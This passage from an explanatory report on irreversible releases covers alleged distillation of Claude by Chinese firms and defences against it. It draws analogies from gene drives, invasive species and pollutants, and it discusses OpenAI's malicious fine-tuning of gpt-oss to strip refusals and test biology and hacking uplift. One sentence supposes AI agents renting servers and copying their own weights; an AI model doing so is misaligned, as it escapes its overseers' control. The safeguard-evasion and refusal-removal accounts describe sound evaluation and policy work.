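The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because the number of exchanges shows a company's effort but doesn't measure how much its model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the harvested data, which only the companies could do for Qwen (Alibaba's models) or Kimi (Moonshot's).

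Anthropic's experiments come closest to such a test. They showed that distillation can substantially improve coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, so a large effect is possible. But not all of the exchanges Anthropic counted became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its development systems, and Zhipu used it to grade other models' answers. Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period.

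Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but they do not distinguish between versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

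The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. This argument does not address the fraudulent accounts and breached terms that make up much of the American complaint. The news site TechInformed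 reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's accusations.

Independent researchers have also questioned the evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes some who saw no proof that Kimi K3 depended on distillation, and Fable 5, one of the models it was allegedly distilled from, had by then been publicly available for less than four weeks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

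Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy, claims only that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. This is a more modest claim than the agencies make, and the published evidence supports it. Anthropic's counts, if roughly right, show that several companies thought Claude's answers were worth great trouble to get, but they don't show whether those companies would have been weeks or years behind without them.

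### Defences against distillation

Safeguards on a hosted model can limit what others learn from it. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards spoiled enough of the answers for Zhipu to give up. Zhipu's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. A developer that trains its model on other models' answers can choose among several models, so one company's safeguards may achieve little if another company offers a similar model with fewer safeguards.

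In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent, which *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes as early evidence. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also looks for networks of linked accounts, blocks requests that resemble distillation and asks some users to verify their identity.

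A 90 per cent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to three companies together in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million, which might be too few to train a general model but enough for a narrow skill. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction will be smaller than the measured one if some distillers have found ways to avoid detection.

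The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the harvested data less useful. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and might never find out.

### Published methods and independent discovery

Developers also learn from one another's papers. In February 2023 Meta published a paper describing LLaMA's design and the mixture of texts it was trained on, but did not publish the model's weights. In April a group led by the company Together released RedPajama, a dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens that followed that mixture. By June two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, had used the dataset to train OpenLLaMA, models that performed about as well as Meta's smaller ones on most of their tests. Even if Meta's takedown notices had erased every leaked file,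 OpenLLaMA would still have existed legally, under a licence that allowed commercial use.

Closed developers often adopt techniques from open models, and improvements in closed systems often inform open research, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A company can keep its newest methods secret, but its staff may take some of them to their next employer, and rivals can study its products.

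A developer may also reproduce a capability after learning only that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed that the model did better when it reasoned longer, but withheld its full reasoning and the details of its training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published its weights and a description of how to train such a model. DeepSeek's main technique was to give the model problems whose answers a computer could check and reward correct answers.

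R1 may be an example of independent discovery, but the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling reasoning from other models to train it. Both could have happened, since a company can invent its own training method and improve the results with a rival's answers. Which contributed more hardly matters for a recall. Even if OpenAI had withdrawn o1-preview the day after its release, other developers would still have known that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

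### The falling cost of training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), combined scores from many tests into one scale of ability and used it to compare how much computing older and newer models needed to reach the same level. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At a constant rate:

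operations needed after t years = operations needed at first ÷ 6ᵗ

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. The table applies the formula to a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations to train, and shows a slower rate for comparison.

| Years later | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
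| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

Suppose a developer trains for 100 days on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 sustains in training. The original run would need about 29,000 chips. Three years later, the same capability would need about 1,070 chips at the threefold rate, or about 134 chips at the sixfold rate, few enough for a small company to rent. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

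This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and applies to the capability in question. Ho and colleagues' estimate is an average over many tests, and the compute needed for a particular skill may fall faster or more slowly. Some skills depend on scarce data, such as unpublished laboratory results, which a better algorithm cannot supply. Some algorithmic improvements also work best in very large training runs, so a small developer may gain less from them.

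The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the latest methods. If the leading companies keep their best methods secret, efficiency will improve more slowly for everyone else. Some of the measured improvement may also come from distillation, because many newer models are trained partly on the outputs of larger ones, and the total excludes the operations used to train those larger models. If so, a developer without access to a larger model's outputs would need more operations than the table shows.

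### How far open models lag behind

How soon a capability becomes widely available depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Published estimates of the average lag range from several months to a year.

Researchers can estimate the lag by matching benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues' scale relies on a formula that predicts how well a model will do on a test:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

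A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. With enough overlapping results, researchers can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, even for models that share no tests. If a closed model first reaches a given ability in January and an open model reaches it in August, the lag at that level is seven months.

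Chinese models in 2026 also lag American ones by an average of seven months, according to Just Security. This is only a rough guide to the gap between closed and open models, because Chinese companies keep some models closed and American companies publish the weights of some of theirs.

Bengio and colleagues rely on expert judgement, reviewing published studies with the advice of a panel that includes representatives of 30 countries. In November 2025 they estimated that open-weight models lagged by less than a year and said the lag had shortened over time. Their 2026 report again estimated less than a year, which is consistent with a lag of seven months.

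Government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute can also test open and closed models under the same conditions, on private tasks that no developer has trained for. If developers have tuned open models for public benchmarks, these tests should show open models lagging further behind closed ones than the benchmarks do. But the tests take time and cover fewer models.

The estimates also depend on which release date we count from. Selected companies had Mythos Preview two months before the public had Fable 5, so an open model that later matched both would have a lag two months longer if we counted from the earlier date. Companies also have unannounced models, so the lag behind the most capable model in existence is longer than any public comparison can show.

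How researchers access a model can also affect their test results. Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude, so a test of Kimi through Moonshot's service could have measured Claude instead. Researchers avoid this problem by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

The open-weight model Kimi K2.7 had no lag on the task that led to Fable's suspension, but the lag may be much longer than seven months for harder cyberattacks. The defenders' head start, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, therefore has to be estimated separately for each dangerous skill.

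### Chips, know-how and running costs

Access to chips still limits who can train a leading model. Just Security puts the American share of the world's high-end computing at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, about a fifth as much. If China's leading training runs were also about a fifth the size of America's, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would make up the difference in about eleven months. Distillation might partly explain why the seven-month estimate is shorter, but so might a decision to concentrate scarce chips on a few large runs. The calculation is crude, since a country's total does not show how much computing a company uses for one model.

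Developers also need know-how that papers leave out. Papers usually describe the training run that worked, with little about the failed ones or how engineers kept thousands of chips running together for months. People learn these things on the job, so the knowledge spreads when they change employers. AI models may be making this knowledge less scarce, because developers can get some of the same advice from them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude in its research on model design and that Zhipu used it to improve its training methods.

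The cost of running a model can limit its misuse, because many of the most capable models perform best when they generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. A criminal who downloads such a model might be able to run one copy slowly, but attacking thousands of targets at once would take far more chips, and renting them would leave payment records. Distillation weakens this limit because it can put some of a large model's abilities into a much smaller one. The small model usually loses some of the large model's breadth, but someone who wants it for one kind of attack may not need that breadth.

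## Gene drives, invasive species and persistent pollutants

Some animals, genes and chemicals are also impossible to collect once released. They spread in different ways, and attempts to undo the damage have varied in success. Conservationists have cleared rats from hundreds of islands, and the ozone layer is recovering, but cane toads are still advancing across Australia more than 90 years after their release.

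### How a gene drive copies itself

Animals that reproduce sexually have their chromosomes in pairs and pass one from each pair to each offspring, so a gene on only one chromosome of a pair reaches about half the offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that reaches more than half.

Engineers build gene drives with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive contains instructions for a cutting enzyme and a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to the matching place on the partner chromosome. After the enzyme cuts there, the cell often repairs the break by using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive and any gene attached to it onto the partner. An animal that inherited one copy therefore passes the drive to nearly all its offspring, and the process repeats in them.

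A short formula shows how fast this works. Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of the gene pool at that place on the chromosome, and let c be the share of cuts that end in a successful copy. If animals mate at random, a fraction q² of them have two copies and always pass the drive on. A fraction 2q(1 − q) have one copy and pass it on with probability (1 + c)/2. The frequency in the next generation, q', is therefore:

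q' = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q[1 + c(1 − q)]

The formula assumes that the drive does not harm its carriers. If c is zero, the frequency never changes, as with an ordinary harmless gene. If c is 0.9 and the drive starts at 1 per cent, its frequency passes 50 per cent in generation 7 and 99 per cent in generation 10.

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Drive with c = 0.5 | Drive with c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
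| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 7.3% | 21.9% |
| 7 | 1% | 15.4% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 41.1% | 99.2% |
| 15 | 1% | 91.9% | over 99.9% |

An insect that breeds once a month would go through ten generations in less than a year. Killing carriers would delay the drive only briefly. While the drive is rare, its frequency multiplies by almost 1.9 each generation, so killing nine tenths of the carriers would set it back by log(10) ÷ log(1.9), or about 3.6 generations. Similarly, deleting nine tenths of the copies of a file would set its spread back by about 3.3 doublings.

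### Resistance and small releases

Real drives usually harm their carriers a little, and they sometimes fail to copy themselves. When the cell repairs the cut without using the template, it tends to leave a mutation that stops the guide from matching the site. That chromosome and its descendants are then resistant to the drive. Some researchers suggested that resistance would stop drives from invading wild populations and could even serve as a safeguard for experiments.

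Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* that this hope is misplaced. A rare drive should become more common whenever f × (1 + c) is greater than 1, where f is the carriers' reproductive success relative to other animals and c is the drive's copying success. In published experiments, c mostly ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive could spread while reducing its carriers' reproductive success by up to 27 per cent.

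The formula ignores chance, which matters when only a few animals carry the drive, so Noble and colleagues also simulated small releases. When 15 carriers were released into a population of 500, with a 10 per cent handicap and a copying success of 0.5, the drive reached an average peak of about 35 per cent of the gene pool before resistance overtook it. Releasing ten animals was nearly always enough for an invasion. Mosquitoes would perhaps require a few dozen, because each mating produces more surviving young and chance plays a larger part. The average peak stayed below 10 per cent only when more than half of the gene pool was resistant from the start.

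Resistance also does not restore the original population, since the drive can die out and still leave a permanent change. In some runs the drive stayed fairly rare, but most of the gene pool ended up with either the drive or the mutations it had caused.

Separating populations gave little protection either. The researchers divided a simulated species into five groups of 100 and let animals occasionally move between them. When an average of one animal moved every two generations, a moderately efficient drive was virtually certain to reach another group. They concluded that self-propagating drives suit projects such as malaria prevention, where people want to change a species everywhere, and warned that a drive tested on an apparently isolated island could spread across borders.

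These results come from a model, and nobody has tested them by releasing a drive. They apply to drives that alter a population, whereas a drive that shrinks a population might kill off its carriers before they reach the next one. In one relevant natural precedent, however, a piece of self-copying DNA called the P element entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another species in the twentieth century and spread to wild populations around the world within a few decades.

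### Local drives and reversal drives

Engineers can design a gene drive to stop spreading on its own. In a split drive, they put the cutting enzyme and the guide in different parts of the genome, so that only one of them copies itself. The other passes to half the offspring as usual and gradually disappears if it handicaps its carriers, after which the copying stops. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next one spread. Nothing helps the first part spread, so it dwindles, followed by the second, and so on down the chain.

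A third design spreads only when it is already common. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, modelled several drives that break an essential gene and carry a working replacement for it. Offspring that inherit the broken gene without the replacement die, which removes ordinary chromosomes from the population. Some of these drives die out below a threshold frequency, so a few carriers that strayed into a neighbouring population would not establish the drive there.

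A threshold makes something like a recall possible. Suppose a drive with a threshold of 40 per cent has reached 80 per cent in a population of 10,000 mosquitoes. Releasing slightly more than 10,000 ordinary mosquitoes would push it below 40 per cent, and it would then decline without further help. People living nearby might object to having twice as many mosquitoes. This method would not work against a self-propagating drive, which can spread again from a handful of carriers.

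Researchers have proposed countering a gene drive with a reversal drive, a second drive that cuts the first one and writes over it. In 2021 researchers reported that a related kind of anti-drive gene stopped a drive from wiping out caged populations of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. Stopping a drive across a continent would be much harder, because the second drive would have to reach every population that the first had reached, and in some models the two go on circulating together. A reversal drive also leaves its own engineered DNA behind, so the population would still be genetically modified. It could not restore a species that the first drive had already made extinct. Noble and colleagues listed self-limiting designs and methods for removing all engineered genes from the wild among the field's most urgent needs.

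### Field trials and international rules in 2026

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended phased testing of gene drives in 2016. Researchers would start in the laboratory, move to confined field studies and then to staged releases, and keep monitoring afterwards. Each phase should show whether the next is safe enough. But even a small field trial of a self-propagating drive may become a full release. Developers can reduce this risk by testing self-limiting versions first, or by working where the species could not survive outdoors.

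Gene-drive mosquitoes were still in contained testing in August 2026, and nobody had released any in Africa, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Scientists in Tanzania had engineered local mosquitoes to block the malaria parasite with molecules that occur naturally in frogs and honeybees. Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa* says this work was done entirely in the laboratory and that more research is needed before field trials.

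The research consortium Target Malaria released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso to prepare for later work. The country's biosafety and environmental agencies and an ethics committee approved the release in July 2025, according to Target Malaria. In August the police raided the institute responsible, and the government suspended the project. GeneConvene's *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* recounts that scientists killed the mosquitoes still in their laboratory, and a government team sprayed insecticide in the village of Souroukoudingan to kill those already released. This attempt at a physical recall took place under easy conditions, because the release was small, it had happened only days or weeks before, and without a drive the modification was likely to fade from the wild population anyway. If the insects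 had carried an efficient drive, the team would have needed to kill nearly every carrier.

Uganda, where Target Malaria also works, has no planned releases. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy, in partnership with a University of California programme.

No treaty deals specifically with gene drives. Countries rejected a moratorium at a UN biodiversity meeting in 2016, and Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* noted that individual countries could regulate trials even though the effects might cross borders. Two years later, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States has never joined, called for case-by-case risk assessment before any release. Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* quotes a view that responsible states would wait for detailed guidance.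 That guidance took six years and is voluntary. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports the research, welcomed it as a turning point in its *Outcome Statement* (2024).

The International Union for Conservation of Nature also rejected a moratorium on engineering wild species and adopted a policy that observers took as support for case-by-case decisions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, write that countries at UN talks in August 2026 only "inched forward" on how to assess new uses of synthetic biology. The next conference ended in Yerevan on 31 October with decisions on synthetic biology, on the risk assessment of modified organisms and on invasive species, but the official announcement, CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan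 Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), does not describe what the countries decided.

Delaying gene drives also carries risks, since malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024. Think Global Health criticizes campaigners for describing the risks of gene drives vividly but not the risks of doing nothing. Gene drives are attractive partly because they keep working without repeated campaigns and funding, but this persistence also makes them hard to withdraw.

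### Rats on islands and toads on a continent

Invasive animals also multiply without help, yet people have removed them completely from many places. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) compiled records of 1,550 eradication attempts made on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, more than half of them against rats. They report that 1,081 of the 1,227 completed attempts (88 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 73 per cent for mice to 96 per cent for stoats and their relatives.

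The 88 per cent success rate leaves out 167 attempts after which the animals came back. Counting these as failures lowers it to 78 per cent (1,081 of 1,394). For rats alone, the rate falls from 88 to 72 per cent, because rats account for 135 of the 167 reinvasions. The higher rate is a better guide to whether a team can kill every animal on an island, but the lower one is better for judging whether the island will stay clear. Both may be somewhat too high, since conservationists have tended to under-report failures.

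Rats are easier to eradicate from a remote island because new ones can arrive only by swimming or by boat, and wardens can watch the landing places. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, glaciers also divided the rats into separate populations, so a team could poison one area at a time between 2011 and 2015 without rats returning from the next. Clearing more than 1,000 square kilometres cost about £10 million, and the island was free of rats by 2018.

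Eradication is harder on inhabited islands, where people keep pets, store food and may object to poison. The success rate on these islands was 82 per cent, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the attempts. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) names local support as one of the main influences on whether larger eradications succeed.

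In 1935 sugar-industry scientists brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland, Australia, to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. They bred the toads and released about 2,400 young. The toads did little to control the beetles. Federal officials stopped the releases late that year, but the first toads were already breeding, and a female can lay thousands of eggs at a time. Officials allowed releases again in 1936. Toads now occupy more than a million square kilometres of Australia. Their poison kills native predators that try to eat them, such as quolls, small carnivorous marsupials.

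The invasion has also sped up, from roughly 10 kilometres a year in the early decades to about 50 in the north of the country. Toads at the front have longer legs than those in long-settled areas, because the fastest toads arrive at the front together and breed with one another. Trapping and volunteer collections reduce the numbers in some places for a while. The most promising plan to stop the advance is to fence off the water points built for cattle in the dry country between the Kimberley and the Pilbara. Toads there depend on that water, so fencing it off could leave a strip that they cannot cross.

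Early detection can make up for the lack of a natural barrier such as the sea. In 1984 a biologist noticed about a square metre of a tropical seaweed, *Caulerpa taxifolia*, beneath the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco. Nobody removed it, and by 2000 it had spread over thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean seabed. In 2000 divers also found the seaweed in two enclosed bodies of water in southern California. Within weeks workers were covering the patches with sheets and pumping chlorine underneath, and by 2006 they had eradicated it at a cost of about $7 million. The Californian seaweed was enclosed as well as treated quickly, so comparing the two cases does not show how much each factor mattered. But removing a square metre of seaweed would have been cheap in Monaco too.

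Gene drives have been proposed as a way to eradicate pests where poison cannot reach them all. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) consider New Zealand, which plans to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. The possums came from Australia, where they are native and protected. If somebody carried a possum with a self-propagating drive back to Australia, the drive could spread through the native population. Esvelt and Gemmell recommend newer drive designs and open international discussion.

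### PCBs and PFAS

Chemicals do not reproduce, so the amount in the environment depends on how much people release and how quickly it breaks down. Starting in 1929, companies worldwide made roughly 1.3 million tonnes of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids used mainly to insulate electrical equipment. PCBs can cause cancer, and they build up in animals' fat and become more concentrated at each step up the food chain. The United States banned their manufacture in 1979. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, gave its members until 2025 to take PCBs out of equipment and until 2028 to deal with the waste.

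Banning a pollutant does little about what has already been released, as the Hudson River in New York shows. Two General Electric factories discharged up to 590 tonnes of PCBs into the river between 1947 and 1977. From 2009 to 2015 the company spent about $1.7 billion dredging the upper river and removed about 140 tonnes, less than a quarter of the highest estimate of the discharge. Much of the rest had washed downstream long before. New York State still advises people not to eat fish from the upper river, almost half a century after the discharges ended.

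PFAS, a family of thousands of chemicals used since the 1940s in non-stick coatings, waterproof fabrics and firefighting foam, show the same pattern. Many of them hardly break down in nature because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency estimated in 2023 that PFAS cost between $50 and $1,000 a pound to buy, and between $2.7 million and $18 million a pound to remove from municipal wastewater and destroy, which is at least 2,700 times as much.

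Stopping production still helped people. The American company 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, one of the best-known PFAS. By 2017–18 the average level in Americans' blood had fallen by more than 85 per cent, because the body slowly gets rid of PFOS and people were taking in less. Most of what 3M had released was still in the environment, but people's exposure, which is what makes them ill, had fallen far more than the total amount. Manufacturers also replaced some of the older compounds with related ones, a few of which turned out to be harmful too.

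### Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and world production peaked at more than a million tonnes a year. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which they later strengthened to require rich countries to end CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

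Nobody has tried to collect the CFCs from the air. Sunlight breaks them down in the stratosphere, so their concentration falls once emissions stop:

share left after t years = e^(−t ÷ average lifetime)

CFC-11, one of the two main types, has an average lifetime of about 52 years, so 38 per cent is left after 50 years. CFC-12 lasts about 100 years, so 61 per cent is left after the same period. The real decline is slower because old foam and refrigerators still leak. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

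Several circumstances made the ban workable. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Industry could develop substitutes at a reasonable price. A fund financed by richer countries has approved more than $4 billion to help developing countries switch, and members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Atmospheric measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 levels were declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China. The emissions dropped again after the authorities there took action.

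### How far the comparisons apply to weights

Model weights are easier to control than toads or gene drives in one respect, because they do not multiply without human help. Somebody has to copy a model, or run software that copies it, and a large model needs costly hardware to run. Laws, platforms and cloud companies can influence those people, so controlling access can achieve more than the biological cases suggest. But just as a few missed rats can repopulate an island, one person who keeps a copy of the weights can redistribute them worldwide. AI agents that could rent servers and copy their own weights would be more like an invasive species, because each copy would no longer need a human decision.

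Weights also do not mutate on their own, so a hash will always identify an exact copy. But toads took decades to evolve longer legs, while people can deliberately fine-tune a model in an afternoon. Anyone who tries to control a model should therefore expect it to change faster than a pest would. Resistance to gene drives suggests a more hopeful comparison. Once a chromosome's target sequence has changed, a drive cannot harm that chromosome, even if the drive is still common. Similarly, once a bank has repaired a flaw in its software, a model can no longer exploit that flaw.

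PCBs in river mud are as poisonous as they were in 1977, but a model loses relative value when better ones appear. Few people would now choose the LLaMA of 2023 over a current open-weight model, so old models may drop out of use without a recall. This helps only with harms that depend on being ahead of other people, such as outwitting a defender who has a newer model. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, the explanation will work just as well ten years later. The pollutant comparison holds for skills like that, and the PFAS evidence that reducing exposure can be worthwhile even when nobody can remove the substance also applies. The closest equivalents for AI would be fewer places to download the model and better protection for the people it could harm.

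The island record is most misleading about borders. Eradication works on islands because the sea keeps reinvasions rare, and even then rats came back 135 times. A file can cross an ocean in minutes, and the only comparable barrier is the one around the developer's servers before release. The two *Caulerpa* outbreaks are also much less relevant here, since a response within weeks was fast enough for a seaweed but would be far too slow for a popular model. Early detection still matters for a leak that only a few people know about, or for an obscure model with hardly any downloads.

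Model weights do not decay. Disks fail after some years, but copying a file to a new one costs almost nothing. If every developer stopped publishing models, the existing ones would remain, whereas the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere has fallen since the Montreal Protocol banned their production. A production ban for AI would therefore work only on models that nobody has released yet. For those, the Protocol is a reasonable guide, because only a few companies can train the most capable models and hosted models offer most customers a substitute. However, two of the conditions behind its success are missing. A given level of AI capability becomes several times cheaper to produce each year, as CFCs did not, so the number of possible producers grows. And no instrument can detect a model running on a private computer the way air samples revealed banned CFC-11 production.

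A field trial of a self-propagating gene drive may turn into a full release. AI developers are better placed in this respect, because they can offer a model as a hosted service for months, watch how people misuse it, and withdraw it if necessary, all before deciding whether to publish the weights. However, such a trial cannot reveal everything that users would do with a copy they could alter.

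## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the decision on a release that cannot be undone

A developer that wants to learn what people might do with an altered copy of its model has to alter one itself before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025. The company explained in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it did so because attackers could fine-tune the models for harm after the release, and OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

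Both models are easy to keep and run. The larger has about 117 billion parameters but fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. The licence lets anyone alter the models and pass them on.

### Malicious fine-tuning

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little when users can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI itself removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, then trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. The researchers called this malicious fine-tuning and kept the resulting models private.

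The test assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This is a demanding standard, because such an attacker could spend a substantial fraction of what the original training cost. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $8.4 million at a rental price of $4 an hour.

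OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a category in its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had recently begun to treat ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High.

One biology test consisted of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The model was worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In a test based on unpublished procedures from scientists' own laboratories, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 per cent, and no model scored as high.

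The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below High. In the model card, o3 leads on all four tests, perhaps because OpenAI tested slightly different versions of gpt-oss for the two documents.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). On most of the biology tests, at least one of these already scored about as well. But gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three on the unpublished procedures. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned version scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model on average. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so the true gap was probably smaller.

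Fine-tuning raised the model's score on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. Without hints, no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

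OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, without significantly advancing them, and published the weights. Casper and colleagues later put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. The number of users is probably much smaller, but no one could realistically find every copy.

The hacking results in particular are out of date, because models such as Mythos 5 are now far better at exploiting software flaws. A developer who repeated OpenAI's test on a leading model today could get a very different result. Developers can also test a model before release only with the methods available at the time, but anyone who keeps the weights can apply better ones later.

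### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results, but not to repeat the fine-tuning, which would have taken a lot of computing. The reviewers were SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures.

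METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, while METR counts eight. Their more important disagreement was over the definition of High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them.

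The thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, so METR thought this test might largely determine whether a model counted as High. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the limit, or whether a slightly higher score would have stopped the release.

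OpenAI also kept the review narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish its account, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights at all, or what might happen if a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, heavily retrained the model and released the result for others to build on. That is a serious omission for an open-weight model, because OpenAI cannot recall retrained versions either.

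Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their results show what one serious attempt achieved, and a more patient attacker might do better.

### The value of waiting

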